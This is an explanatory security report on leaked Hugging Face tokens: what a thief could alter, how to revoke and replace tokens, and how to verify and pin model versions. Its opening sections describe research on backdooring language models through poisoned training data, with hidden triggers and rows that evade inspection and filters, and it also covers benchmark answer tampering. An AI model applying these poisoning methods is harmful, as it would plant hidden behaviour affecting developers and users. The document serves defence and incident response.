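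The study did not show that 250 documents can make a model do something dangerous. According to Anthropic's own summary, the team chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure without further training, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises a similar doubt about using the result to predict data theft by the most advanced models.

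The main experiment also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test of the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in one model and cut its success rate to below 30% in another. But the extra training targeted the behavior the attacker had planted, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not do that.

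A leaked write token for a popular dataset removes much of the difficulty of getting text into a training set. Anthropic argued that the findings were of limited use to attackers because this is their main difficulty. That argument is reasonable for the open web, where attackers don't have such access.

Two papers from 2026 tested more realistic behavior, with mixed results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned training data could make a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The researchers trained models of three sizes on web text that was 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 short documents, and then trained each model on clean data to act as an assistant that operates a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32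 attempts per request on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

The figure was 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger. Those documents contained roughly as much text as the 250 longer ones in the gibberish study, which suggests that it takes considerably more poisoned text to make a model take a harmful action than to make it produce gibberish. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues did not test 2,500 documents with the folder-name trigger, which had worked much better.

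Graf and colleagues planted opinions instead, such as a preference for one car brand over another. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favored the chosen brand or company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Instruction training on clean data cut the difference to 2.6 points. This training removed more of the effect from larger models than from smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

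The two results may be compatible. Ordinary training conversations could easily dilute a general preference, but they are unlikely to include a hidden trigger, so they would probably do little to remove the model's response to it. Neither paper tested a model close to the size of the leading ones. For someone assessing a leaked token, the safest conclusion is that a dataset's size gives little protection. 250 is not a fixed threshold, because the amount needed depends on the behavior and on what training follows.

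### Whether anyone would notice the altered rows

In organization A's dataset, 250 altered rows out of ten million are 0.0025%, or a proportion of 0.000025. If somebody inspects 1,000 rows at random, the chance that at least one is an altered row is

1 − (1 − 0.000025)^1,000 ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5%.

The expression in brackets is the chance that a single row is clean, and raising it to the power of 1,000 gives the chance that all 1,000 are. To have a 95% chance of seeing an altered row, the inspector would have to read about 120,000 rows, which would take over 330 hours at ten seconds per row.

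The inspector would also have to recognize the row as harmful. Several hundred words of gibberish would be obvious, but a slightly wrong answer to an obscure question could easily pass. In some experiments, the poisoned rows contain no visible sign of the behavior they cause in the model.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the new model answered in German 72% of the time if the request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

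The clean data seems to have helped the model learn that the name was what mattered. So a developer who suspected the 5,000 rows and trained a model on them alone would have found nothing wrong.

The number-list trick may depend on the attacker and the developer starting from the same model, but a second experiment, using bird names from an 1838 book, produced a similar effect without a shared model. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned rows. With 600 obsolete bird names and many modern ones, two different models adopted a 19th-century manner in over 70% of their answers to Michael. When Clarke and colleagues retested one of these models with only 100 obsolete names, it did so in 7.7% of its answers.

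Automated filters also have trouble with small attacks. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for datasets of images and captions that removed every poisoned example when 20% of a dataset was poisoned, cutting the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 4%. But the paper also reports that the filter can miss small sets of poisoned examples, and 250 rows in ten million is only 0.0025% of a dataset.

Comparing the dataset with an earlier copy would reveal all 250 rows at once, but only if someone had kept a copy and had a reason to check.

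### Changed test answers

Many datasets on the Hub are benchmarks, which people use to test models. If an attacker changes the answers in a benchmark, the next person to download and run it gets a wrong score. This attack doesn't depend on anyone training a model on the data.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model answers 900 of them correctly. If an attacker replaces 50 randomly chosen answers in the answer key with wrong ones, the model's score will fall from 90% to about 85.5%, because it probably got about 45 of those 50 questions right. An attacker who knows how the model responds could also raise its score to 95% by taking 50 questions it gets wrong and making its wrong answers the official ones. Rival models that had answered those questions correctly would lose points.

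An attacker who changed the answers in a benchmark dataset could shift models' scores. A difference of five points could determine which model a company buys or, if the benchmark tests safety, whether a developer releases a model. The change might also look legitimate in the repository's history, since maintainers sometimes correct wrong answers.

Tampering with a benchmark is easier to discover than poisoning training data. Benchmarks tend to be small enough for people to read, and anyone with an older copy would get a different score for the same model. Some maintainers keep the answers on a private server, so a token for the public repository would let an attacker change only the questions.

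### Loading scripts that run code

Until 2025, an attacker with write access to a dataset could also have used it to attack the computers that downloaded it. Some dataset repositories included a loading script, a Python program that fetched the data and arranged it into rows. Hugging Face's datasets library, which many developers use to download data, would run the script on the user's machine. The attacker could have put almost any code in that script.

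*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports a scan of the Hub that found nine malicious loading scripts among more than 176,000 datasets, compared with 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. Hugging Face also had to turn off its online preview for datasets with scripts because people were abusing it, according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

The library stopped running these scripts in version 4.0.0, released in July 2025. The trust_remote_code option, which had let users approve a script, no longer works for datasets. Users reported running into the change on Hugging Face's public issue tracker that month. If an attacker added a script to a dataset today, anyone loading it with a current version of the library would get an error, which would probably draw attention to the attack. The latest version is 5.2.0, released on November 9, 2026,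 according to Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026).

Older versions still run scripts. Some people had a reason to keep them, because the change broke datasets whose owners had not converted them to a plain data format, including GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. When NelsonGc reported the problem in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, a maintainer replied that they had no time to fix it.

In *Cannot load Conll2003*, another forum thread, replies to a user with a similar error suggested going back to an older version of the library or loading a copy of the dataset from a different account. The older version would make the user vulnerable to malicious scripts again. Using the copy avoids that but requires trusting whoever controls the other account.

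The change to the library also did not cover every system that processes datasets. A year later, in July 2026, attackers got into Hugging Face's own servers partly through a dataset loader that ran remote code. Hugging Face has since closed that route.

### How this compares with altering a model directly

Most attackers who could alter either a model or a dataset would do better to alter the model. A changed model reaches the next person who downloads it, and the attacker can test the backdoor beforehand. Someone who poisons a dataset has to guess how others will filter it, what else they will mix in and how they will train, and may never find out whether the attack worked.

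Poisoned data can spread well beyond the original dataset. Every model trained on the altered version could pick up the behavior the attacker planted, and so could models that other people build from those. People may also copy the altered rows into new datasets, as they did with the leaked keys that Ayrey found.

Damage from a poisoned dataset is also harder to trace and repair than damage from replaced model weights. If an attacker replaces a model's weights, the owner can compare the file with an earlier version and restore that version. A developer who trains on poisoned data has no clean version of the finished model for comparison, and to connect strange behavior to the dataset, they would have to suspect the data and know which commit they used. The dataset's owner can revert the bad commit within minutes of finding it, but this doesn't fix models already trained on it. Developers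 may have to retrain those models, and the dataset's owner often has no way of knowing who those developers are.

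## Revoking a leaked token and replacing it

A thief can use a leaked token only while Hugging Face accepts it, so whoever responds to a leak should disable the token before doing anything else. A sensible order is:

1. Revoke the token. Until then, an attacker can keep copying files and can undo any repairs.
2. List what the token could reach. The list shows which secrets to replace, which repositories to check and whom to warn.
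3. Rotate every other secret stored beside the token or within its reach. Revoking a Hugging Face token does nothing about a stolen database password.
4. Create a replacement with narrower permissions. This gets the program working again and limits the damage from another leak.
5. Remove the old token from the code and its history. The string is useless by now, so this can wait.

Deleting the file comes last because it does not disable the token. Hugging Face's servers check the token against their own records, whether or not the file it leaked from still exists. Copies may also remain in the Git history, in forks and datasets, and on the attacker's computer.

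If an owner revokes a leaked token before replacing it, every program that uses the token stops working. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each application, so that an owner can disable one without breaking the others. Preparing a replacement first could be reasonable for a token that can only read a few unimportant files, but not for one that can change a popular model, since an attacker needs only seconds to alter a chat template.

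The owner should still note the token's name, type and permissions before revoking it, because a whoami request cannot retrieve them once the token stops working.

### Ways to revoke a token

| Method | Who can use it | Where the leaked value stops working | Can it work again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | Its owner | Everywhere | No |
| Rotate the token | Its owner | Everywhere | No, but the owner gets a new value |
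| Deny the token | Administrators of a Team or Enterprise organization that requires approval | In that organization | Yes, if an administrator later approves it |
| Revoke the token within an organization | Administrators of an Enterprise organization | In that organization | No |
| Submit the token to the public endpoint | Anyone who has its value | Everywhere | No |

Rotating a token gives it a new value but keeps its name and permissions, according to mishig25's *Document token rotation, fine-grained overview, and permission scopes*, written for Hugging Face's documentation. Rotation is the quickest way to get a program running again, but a classic write token still has the same permissions afterward. An owner in a hurry could rotate the token now and switch to a narrower one later that day.

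Enterprise administrators can see the tokens that have access to their organization and revoke one without knowing its value. They can also revoke a leaked token by sending its value to the organization's own API endpoint. Hugging Face's *Docs/revoke token api* added instructions for this in March 2026. With either method, the token still works on its owner's personal repositories and in other organizations.

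Revoking a token within one organization is therefore a poor response to a public leak. An administrator who has the leaked token's value should use the public endpoint, which protects everyone the token could harm. The organization's controls are more useful when an administrator notices a risky token in the list but does not have its value.

Organizations on free accounts have neither of these controls. If their administrators know whose token leaked but do not have its value, they can lower that member's role or remove the member. A token cannot do more in an organization than its owner can, so this limits the damage to that organization but not to anything else the token can reach.

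A token that an organization has denied or revoked produces a 403 (access refused) error. Someone who tests the token only on that organization's models could wrongly conclude that it no longer works anywhere.

### The public endpoint

Anyone who finds a Hugging Face token can send it to /api/credentials/revoke on Hugging Face's site, without logging in or having rights over the owner's account. One request can contain several tokens. Hugging Face immediately disables every token it recognizes and emails the owner, who must create a new one to restore access. The company advises supplying the token through a file or an environment variable, because a token typed into a command can remain in the command history.

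The endpoint returns "202 Accepted" whether or not the submitted tokens exist. Hugging Face says this prevents people from using the endpoint to find out which tokens are real.

This is sensible but adds only modest protection. A thief can already test a token with whoami, which reveals the owner's name and leaves the token working. A thief could also use the endpoint to break the owner's programs, but that is one of the less harmful uses of a stolen token.

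A mistyped token gets the same reply as a real one, so the owner can't tell from the reply whether the leaked token was revoked. The owner can check by sending a whoami request with the leaked token, which Hugging Face's server should refuse if the revocation worked.

Hugging Face does not seem to have published when it introduced this endpoint. On May 31, 2026, its instructions for organizations covered only revocation within one organization. By late August, they recommended the public endpoint for disabling a token everywhere. The endpoint does not appear in the company's changelog for May 28 to June 30. Hugging Face therefore probably documented the endpoint in the summer of 2026, but the endpoint may have been running earlier.

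GitHub already had a similar service for its own tokens. In March 2026, it extended the service to more types of credential, including those that applications use to act for a user (GitHub, 2026).

### What else an attacker may have changed

A list of what the token could do should cover more than file access. The text by mishig25 lists 38 permissions that a fine-grained token can have, including changing a Space's secrets, altering billing settings and starting jobs on Hugging Face's computers. An attacker might run up a bill by starting jobs, without touching a model.

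One permission allows a token to create other tokens. An attacker with such a token could have created a second one before the owner revoked the first, and the second would still work. The owner should therefore check the account's token list and delete any unfamiliar tokens.

Trusted Publishers, which let an automated job publish to the Hub without a stored token, could similarly let a thief back in after the token is revoked. Anyone with the write role in a repository can manage its publishers, according to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, so a thief with a write token might have been able to add their own build system. Hugging Face does not say whether adding a publisher requires logging in. The company logs each addition and removal, and the owner can check the list in the repository's settings.

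### Rotating the other secrets

The other secrets in the same file as the token are the most at risk. The owner should also rotate the secrets of any Space the token could change and any credentials in private repositories it could read.

Before putting new secrets into a Space, the owner should make sure that nobody has altered its code, because altered code could send the new secrets to the attacker too.

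Many services let an old key and a new one work at the same time, so the owner of a leaked key has to cancel it as well as create a new one.

### Fine-grained tokens and service accounts

For most programs, the best replacement is a fine-grained token that covers only the repositories and actions the program needs. Hugging Face gives the example of a server that uses one gated model. An employee requests access to the model and creates a token that can read only that model. Colleagues can then use the token on the server without gaining access to the employee's private models.

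A hurried developer choosing among dozens of permissions may select too many. Hugging Face added five presets in July 2026 that can help: Read-Only, Inference, Write, CI/CD (automated software testing and publishing) and Full Access. The form summarizes what each preset allows, and a company can send employees a link that opens the form with the right preset already selected.

The presets are quicker, but a leaked Full Access token could be nearly as dangerous as a classic write token, or more dangerous. An owner who wants a token for a single model should probably choose its permissions individually with the Custom option.

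Enterprise organizations can use service accounts for programs that should not depend on one employee. A leaked service account token does not give access to anyone's personal repositories or to other organizations. Administrators can add these accounts to resource groups, and Hugging Face does not charge for them as extra users. Their tokens can still be stolen from wherever the program stores them.

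### Trusted Publishers

A Trusted Publisher removes the stored token altogether. Suppose a company trains a model using code on GitHub and publishes each new version to the Hub. Hugging Face describes the process as follows:

1. The company opens the model's settings on the Hub and names the GitHub repository allowed to publish there. It can also name a branch and a workflow file, which contains the instructions for the job.
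2. When the job runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the repository, branch and workflow.
3. The job sends this statement to Hugging Face, which checks the signature and compares the details with the settings. They must match exactly.
4. Hugging Face returns a token that can change only that model and expires after 60 minutes.

A stolen short-lived token would still work for up to an hour, which is long enough to replace a model's files.

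The company also has to protect its GitHub account. Anyone who can change the approved workflow could use it to publish a harmful model, and Hugging Face would accept it. If the company names only the GitHub repository, any workflow on any branch of that repository can publish. Hugging Face recommends naming the branch and workflow too.

Trusted Publishers work with GitLab, CircleCI and other systems that can issue such statements. Another version is for users whose jobs only need to download gated models. Its tokens also last an hour, but they cannot change anything or read private repositories, so a job that downloads a private model still needs another kind of token, such as a fine-grained one.

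| Replacement | Whose access it uses | How long it lasts | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained token | One person's | Until revoked | Chosen repositories and actions |
| Service account token | An organization's | Until revoked | Chosen resources of that organization |
| Trusted Publisher for a repository | An approved job's | One hour | Read and change one repository |
| Trusted Publisher for a user | One person's | One hour | Read gated repositories open to that person |

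Hugging Face uses this method for some of its own work. In October 2026, it switched an automated job for diffusers, its library for running image and video models, to a Trusted Publisher token, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026).

### Policies that refuse broad tokens

An organization can also restrict the tokens its members use. Administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can choose among three policies, which Hugging Face defines as follows:

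| Policy | Classic tokens | Fine-grained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Accepted | Accepted |
| Fine-grained tokens only | Refused | Accepted |
| Administrator approval required | Refused | Accepted after approval |

Refusing classic tokens would prevent the common case in which a member's personal token also gives access to the organization's models, but it might not stop a fine-grained token with excessive permissions. Requiring approval gives an administrator a chance to catch such a token, and Hugging Face notifies up to five administrators when a member requests access.

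The approval policy has a gap because Hugging Face automatically approves fine-grained tokens that administrators create. Administrators have the most power, so their leaked tokens could do the most harm. An organization that wants a second person to review those tokens would have to arrange it separately.

### The plan to retire classic tokens

In May 2024, Hugging Face said it would retire classic tokens "in the near future", and TechTarget quoted the company calling fine-grained tokens "the new default".

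In August 2026, Hugging Face still offered classic read and write tokens, and organizations accepted them unless an administrator chose otherwise, as they had in October 2024, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Releasebot's collection of Hugging Face changelog entries from mid-October to November 6, 2026 includes no announcement that these tokens would be retired.

Hugging Face does not seem to have explained the delay. Disabling every classic token at once would break many old scripts, so some caution is understandable. But the company could stop issuing new ones, or make new organizations refuse them by default, without affecting existing programs. Until then, owners have to choose the safer option themselves.

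### Scanning after each upload

Hugging Face checks uploads for leaked secrets, which can help owners respond sooner. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that the company runs TruffleHog each time a user pushes files. When TruffleHog finds a string that looks like a credential, it tests the string with the service that issued it. If the credential works, Hugging Face sends an email.

The company does not email users about credentials that fail the test, though it warns that some of these may still work, for example if a network error interrupted the test. Users can also turn the emails off. A user who has received no warning therefore cannot assume that a repository is free of leaked credentials.

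The email seems to go to the person who uploaded the file, which works well when people leak their own tokens. But most of the Hugging Face tokens that Ayrey traced in public datasets belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher, and emailing the publisher would not tell the owner to revoke the token.

Hugging Face seems to revoke some leaked tokens automatically, but it is unclear how often. In 2024, SecurityWeek quoted the company as saying that it had expanded its system for finding leaked tokens and would "proactively invalidate them". The company has not published which leaks trigger revocation or how quickly it happens, and its explanation of scanning mentions only emails, not revocation. The working tokens that Ayrey found in public datasets show that automatic revocation misses some leaks even on the company's own site.

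GitHub also scans public repositories for Hugging Face tokens. It reports leaks of some types of credential directly to the company that issued them, which can then revoke the credentials. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* has a column that marks these types.

In 2023, Hugging Face said it was working with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public repositories. GitHub may send it leaked tokens as part of that work, but the statement does not establish this. An owner should revoke a leaked token without waiting to find out.

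Owners can search for further copies of the leaked token with TruffleHog. Leon gives commands for scanning all the models, datasets and Spaces that a user or organization owns. The scan can include discussions and proposed changes, where people sometimes paste code. When Leon announced TruffleHog's scanning feature, it did not cover files stored with Git LFS, a system for large files.

### Cleaning up the code

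Once the leaked token no longer works, the owner should change the program to read the new token from somewhere outside the code. Otherwise the next developer may paste another token into the same line.

Removing the old token from Git history takes more care. A commit hash depends on a repository's contents and history, so rewriting an old commit changes its hash and those of all later commits. Anyone who has pinned one of those later commits may no longer be able to download it. Rewriting can also destroy evidence of when the token leaked and whether anyone changed other files, so the owner should save an untouched copy of the repository first.

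Removing a revoked token from a repository's history has fairly small benefits, though it does stop scanners from flagging the token again. Rewriting the history is usually safe for a rarely used notebook, but a popular model's repository may be better left as it is.

### A worked example

Mara, the hypothetical researcher, publishes a notebook on GitHub on March 3. One cell's saved output contains her classic write token, and another cell contains a key for a cloud storage account. She has the write role in organization A, which is on a Team plan, and the read role in organization B, which has a free account.

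A stranger finds the token on May 9 and submits it to the public endpoint. Hugging Face disables the token, so no copy of it works in either organization, and emails Mara. She sends a whoami request with the old value, and the server rejects it.

Mara then works out what a thief could have done with her token during those 67 days. She remembers that B gave her the write role for two weeks in April while a colleague was away, so a thief could have changed B's models during that time. She would have missed this if she had checked only her current role, which is read.

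| Where | What a thief could have done | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's own repositories | Copied or changed them | Mara checks them for unfamiliar commits |
| Organization A | Copied or changed any repository | Mara warns A's administrators, who check for changes |
| Organization B | Copied private models at any time, and changed repositories for two weeks in April | Mara warns B's administrators, who check the April commits |
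| Mara's Space | Changed its code to steal its three secrets | Mara checks the code, then rotates all three |
| Cloud storage | Used the key in the notebook | Mara creates a new key and cancels the old one |

One of the Space's secrets is a different Hugging Face token. Revoking the leaked token did not disable it, so Mara deletes it separately. If it was also a classic token, she has to consider what a thief could have reached with it. She also checks for tokens she did not create in her account, and for unfamiliar Trusted Publishers in the repositories she could change.

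Next, Mara considers what each program needs. The notebook only downloads one private model from A, so she creates a fine-grained token with read access to that model and stores the token outside the notebook. She makes a separate read-only token for the model her Space uses. A nightly job on GitHub had been using the leaked token to upload a model to A. She sets up a Trusted Publisher for that job, limited to the main branch and one workflow.

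She then clears the notebook's saved output and removes the cloud storage key from its code. Nobody else depends on the notebook, so she saves a copy of its Git history and rewrites the original history to remove the secrets.

A's administrators decide to accept only fine-grained tokens. They warn members first, because any program still using a classic token will lose access to A. B cannot adopt this policy on a free account, so another member's leaked classic token could expose B's private models in the same way.

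## Checking whether files were changed and choosing which version to download

Revoking a leaked token prevents further changes but does not undo earlier ones. Mara's token was public from March 3 to May 9, so the administrators of organization A still need to find out whether anyone altered a model during those 67 days. People who download A's models usually don't know about the leak, so their method of choosing a version has to protect them without that knowledge.

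The owner of a repository has several kinds of evidence, and none of them is enough alone.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commit history | Which files changed, and in what order | Changes that somebody has squashed or overwritten |
| Author names | Who supposedly made each change | A false name |
| File hashes | Whether a file matches an independent copy | Why two files differ |
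| Audit logs | Which account made a change, and from where | Who was using the account |
| Signed commits | Whether the holder of a particular key made a commit | Anything about unsigned commits |

### Commit history and author names

An ordinary upload adds a commit that lists the changed files. A's administrators can review each commit since March 3 and ask the person named on it whether they made it. They should check small files as carefully as large ones, because a harmful chat template may differ from the original by only a few lines.

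The name on a commit is weak evidence of who made it. Git checks whether someone may push to a repository, but not whether the name they give is their own. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out that anyone can make a commit as Elon Musk. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) warns that a thief with stolen credentials can impersonate the victim's colleagues this way in any repository the thief can push to. With Mara's token, a thief could have put the name of A's lead developer on a malicious commit. Git also lets people set a commit's date, so a commit dated February could have been pushed in April.

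Someone with write access may also be able to squash several commits into one or overwrite a branch with a different history, which Jiang and colleagues included among the risks of unsigned repositories. A history with no suspicious commits therefore does not prove that nobody changed the files.

An older copy of the repository can reveal a rewritten history, because rewriting changes the commit hashes. Suppose a colleague downloaded one of A's models on February 20 and has the hash of the newest commit from that day. If that commit is still in the main branch's history, nobody has rewritten anything before it, and the administrators need to check only the later commits. If it is missing, somebody has rewritten the history, and the administrators should compare every file, although the reason could be innocent, such as removing an old password.

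### Comparing file hashes

The Hub identifies each large file stored with Git LFS by its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint of its contents. An administrator can calculate the hash of a backup and compare it with the Hub's value without downloading the model again. If the hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

The backup used to check the files must date from before the leak, and the thief must not have been able to change it. This rules out a list of hashes stored in the same repository. A copy on the server that trained the model would be much better.

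Another good source is the cache, a folder on each user's computer where Hugging Face's library keeps downloaded files. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the library keeps older files when it downloads newer ones, so anyone who used the model in February may still have the original. The cache has a folder for each downloaded commit and normally names large files by their SHA-256 hashes, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. The administrator should still recalculate the hash, because altering a file doesn't change its name.

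A mismatch needs an explanation, but it does not prove an attack, because developers often replace weights to fix a mistake or publish a better version. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found changes to model files in about 33% of the models it studied. The administrators need to find the person who made the change and, if possible, the training run that produced the new file.

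### Audit logs and download totals

Hugging Face's audit logs let an organization's administrators review changes to repositories, settings and billing. Each entry gives the username, location, IP address and action. In 2024 Hugging Face offered these logs only to Enterprise customers, so an organization on a free account, like B, would not have had them.

The address is useful because a thief using Mara's token would appear in the log as Mara. If her account changed a model from an address in a country she has never visited, the administrators would have good reason to suspect theft. Automated jobs are harder to judge because they often run on cloud servers whose addresses change between runs.

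Copying a private model doesn't create a commit, but it may show up in download totals. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes a page that shows administrators how much data each member has downloaded and the date of their last download. If an account that normally downloads 20 GB a month suddenly downloads 3 TB, somebody has probably used it to copy a lot of models, but the theft of one small model would be easy to miss. The page doesn't show which repositories or files were downloaded, and it counts only traffic through Hugging Face's content delivery network.

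### Signed commits

A developer can prove who made a commit by signing it with GPG, an encryption program. GPG creates a private key, which stays on the developer's computer, and a matching public key, which the developer adds to their Hugging Face profile. The Hub marks a commit "Verified" if its signature matches the public key and "Unverified" if the Hub cannot confirm the signature. It does not mark unsigned commits.

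A thief who has only Mara's access token cannot sign commits with her private key. If she signs all her commits, an unsigned one in her name should raise suspicion. This check does not work if she signs only occasionally.

Few Hub users have signed their commits. In the August 2022 snapshot that Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) had signed commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) counted individual commits in models with at least five commits. About 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits made in 2023 were signed, and Hugging Face could verify only 296 of them, or about one in every 6,800 commits made that year.

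The low numbers probably have more to do with Hugging Face's policy than with ignorance of the danger. Maven Central, a site for Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no noticeable increase in signing after well-known attacks on software suppliers, so a leaked token may not lead many developers to start signing.

Outsiders also had trouble checking signatures themselves, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys when Schorlemmer and colleagues did their study. A user explained in *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, that Git's own verification command therefore gave different results from the website. The reply was that Hugging Face had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for it.

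Administrators should also treat the "Verified" badge with some caution. It appears on a commit called "Upload tool" in *hf-model-downloads*, a Space by m-ric, a Hugging Face employee. The title looks as if a program generated it, and the page doesn't show which key signed the commit. If Hugging Face itself signs commits made through its website or library, a thief who uploaded files with a stolen token could get the same badge. An administrator should therefore ask Mara about a verified commit too.

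### Signed models

A commit signature covers one set of changes, and a repository can mix signed and unsigned commits. Model signing covers the released files instead. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list. With Sigstore, an open-source signing system, a public log records the signature, and anyone who wants to use the model can check the signature (*Sentry*, 2025). The chip company NVIDIA signs models in its own catalogue, NGC.

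Someone with a stolen Hugging Face token could replace a signed model's weights, but could not sign the new weights as the publisher. They could also delete the signature, so signing protects only downloaders who know that the model should have one. There does not seem to be a published count of signed models on the Hub.

The developer's signature covers only the original weights, but many people run a quantized copy that someone else made. Whoever made the copy can sign it too, though this proves only where the copy came from, not that it is a faithful conversion.

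To check the conversion, a user would have to repeat it and get exactly the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on the Hub, of which 198 contained suitable files. None recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce the files reliably, mainly because the GGUF format has no field for details of the software build that made the file, and the model descriptions did not supply them either.

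This does not mean that the files are suspicious. After working out two missing settings for four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors. Without an exact match, a user has to judge whether small differences come from tampering. In their tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for normal variation between computers, and a carefully targeted edit went undetected. Repeating the conversion also gives no protection if a thief altered the original weights first, because a correct conversion would preserve the changes.

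### What a program downloads by default

Most people who download a model do none of these checks. Their programs fetch the newest commit on main, the default in Hugging Face's library.

A cached copy offers only limited protection against altered files. When a program loads the model again, the library checks whether main has moved to a new commit and, if so, downloads any files that have changed. A server that has used a harmless version for a year could therefore load altered weights the next time it restarts.

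When the owner restores the original files, programs get the clean version the next time they request the model, but a program that is already running keeps the altered weights in memory until it reloads them. An offline computer keeps using the version its cache last recorded as main.

An owner who finds a malicious commit should therefore publish its hash. Users can then look in their caches for a folder with that name. If they find one, the computer downloaded at least one file from the bad commit. A missing folder is weaker evidence that it didn't, because somebody may have cleared the cache, and many cloud servers start with an empty cache each time.

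### Pinning a commit

Users can avoid unexpected changes by pinning, which means setting the library's revision option to a full 40-character commit hash. If a thief later pushes new weights to the main branch, the program still gets the old ones.

The revision setting also accepts the name of a branch or a tag (a label such as v1.0 that developers attach to a release). These names give much weaker protection than a commit ID because someone with write access can move them to a different commit. Rule *B615* in Bandit, an open-source security checker for Python code, warns about any Hub download that is not pinned to a commit, even if the code names a tag.

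Pinning also helps against the danger Unit 42 described, in which a stranger takes over an abandoned name. The stranger can recreate the model's address but not a commit with the same hash, so a pinned download should fail instead of fetching the stranger's files.

A pin keeps whichever version the user chose, even if it had been altered, so someone who pinned A's model in April could have kept an altered version. A commit from before a known leak is safer, as is one whose hashes match a copy from another source. If neither is available, a commit that has been public for several months is probably a better choice than one published today, because other users have had time to notice crude malware, though they may not have noticed a backdoor with a rare trigger.

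Software does not always apply a pin to everything it downloads. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes a flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers. Even when an operator pinned a model, vLLM would fetch some of its code or weights from the latest version. Anyone who relies on pinning should check the cache to see which commits the program downloaded.

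Another 2026 flaw could defeat a safety check if the download wasn't pinned to a commit. The affected code downloaded a configuration file, checked whether it was safe, and then separately requested the whole model. If somebody updated the repository between the two requests, the program would check one commit and load another, according to Checkmarx's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*. The gap is short, so an attacker would need good timing or luck. With a pin, both requests would fetch the same commit.

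The main drawback of pinning is that users miss improvements. If a developer corrects a broken chat template or replaces faulty weights, a pinned program will not receive the fix. Developers on the Hub often make such changes without giving the model a new version number, so users may not hear about them. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), which treats unpinned models as a flaw in a program's design, recommends recording the exact version used and updating it through a deliberate review. A company with one important model could look at new commits once a month, compare the small files line by line and test the new weights before changing the pin.

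### How many projects pin

Two studies suggest that few projects pin their models to a specific version. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 GitHub applications with at least 100 stars each, as they stood in February 2024. Only 47 (12%) specified a version for at least one model. That figure overstates how many were protected, because the study counted tags as well as commit hashes and included models from PyTorch Hub, a different service.

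In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel applied a stricter test to 1,668 GitHub repositories that used Hugging Face's Transformers library. They classed 1,618 as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and only two as safe. Hinds founded an AI security company, but the pair published their scanning code, so others can check the result.

Both studies may understate how often people pin models in practice. An automated scan of source code could miss a commit hash that a company keeps in a private settings file, and some of the flagged code may be examples that nobody runs. The studies also counted projects rather than downloads, and one large company that pins its models could account for more downloads than hundreds of small projects that don't.

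### How many downloads an altered file could reach

Suppose one of A's models has 720,000 downloads a month. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so this is about 1,000 downloads an hour. If a thief replaces the weights and the owner restores them later, the number of affected downloads is roughly

affected downloads = downloads per hour × hours before repair × (1 − share pinned to an earlier commit).

| Time before repair | If nobody pins | If a fifth of downloads are pinned |
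|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 800 |
| 6 hours | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| 3 days | 72,000 | 57,600 |

A fifth is probably too high, given the two studies. If the share were 12%, six hours would affect 5,280 downloads. For the owner, finding the change quickly matters far more than the exact share, because repairing the file after one hour instead of six prevents five-sixths of the affected downloads. The calculation assumes a steady download rate, but downloads may cluster when people start work or nightly jobs run.

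Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub counts every request for certain files, usually a small configuration file. This includes requests for only the file's metadata, which a program may send to check whether its cached copy is current. The download totals therefore don't show how many people downloaded a model. The 6,000 downloads in the example could come from 500 servers that each restarted 12 times. Each server would normally fetch the altered weights once and then use its cache, so 500 machines would be affected.

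The Hub also counts each GGUF file separately, which can inflate a model's download count. A user who copies a repository with ten GGUF files adds ten downloads. For datasets, the Hub counts everything that one IP address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. A dataset and a model with the same count may therefore have very different numbers of users.

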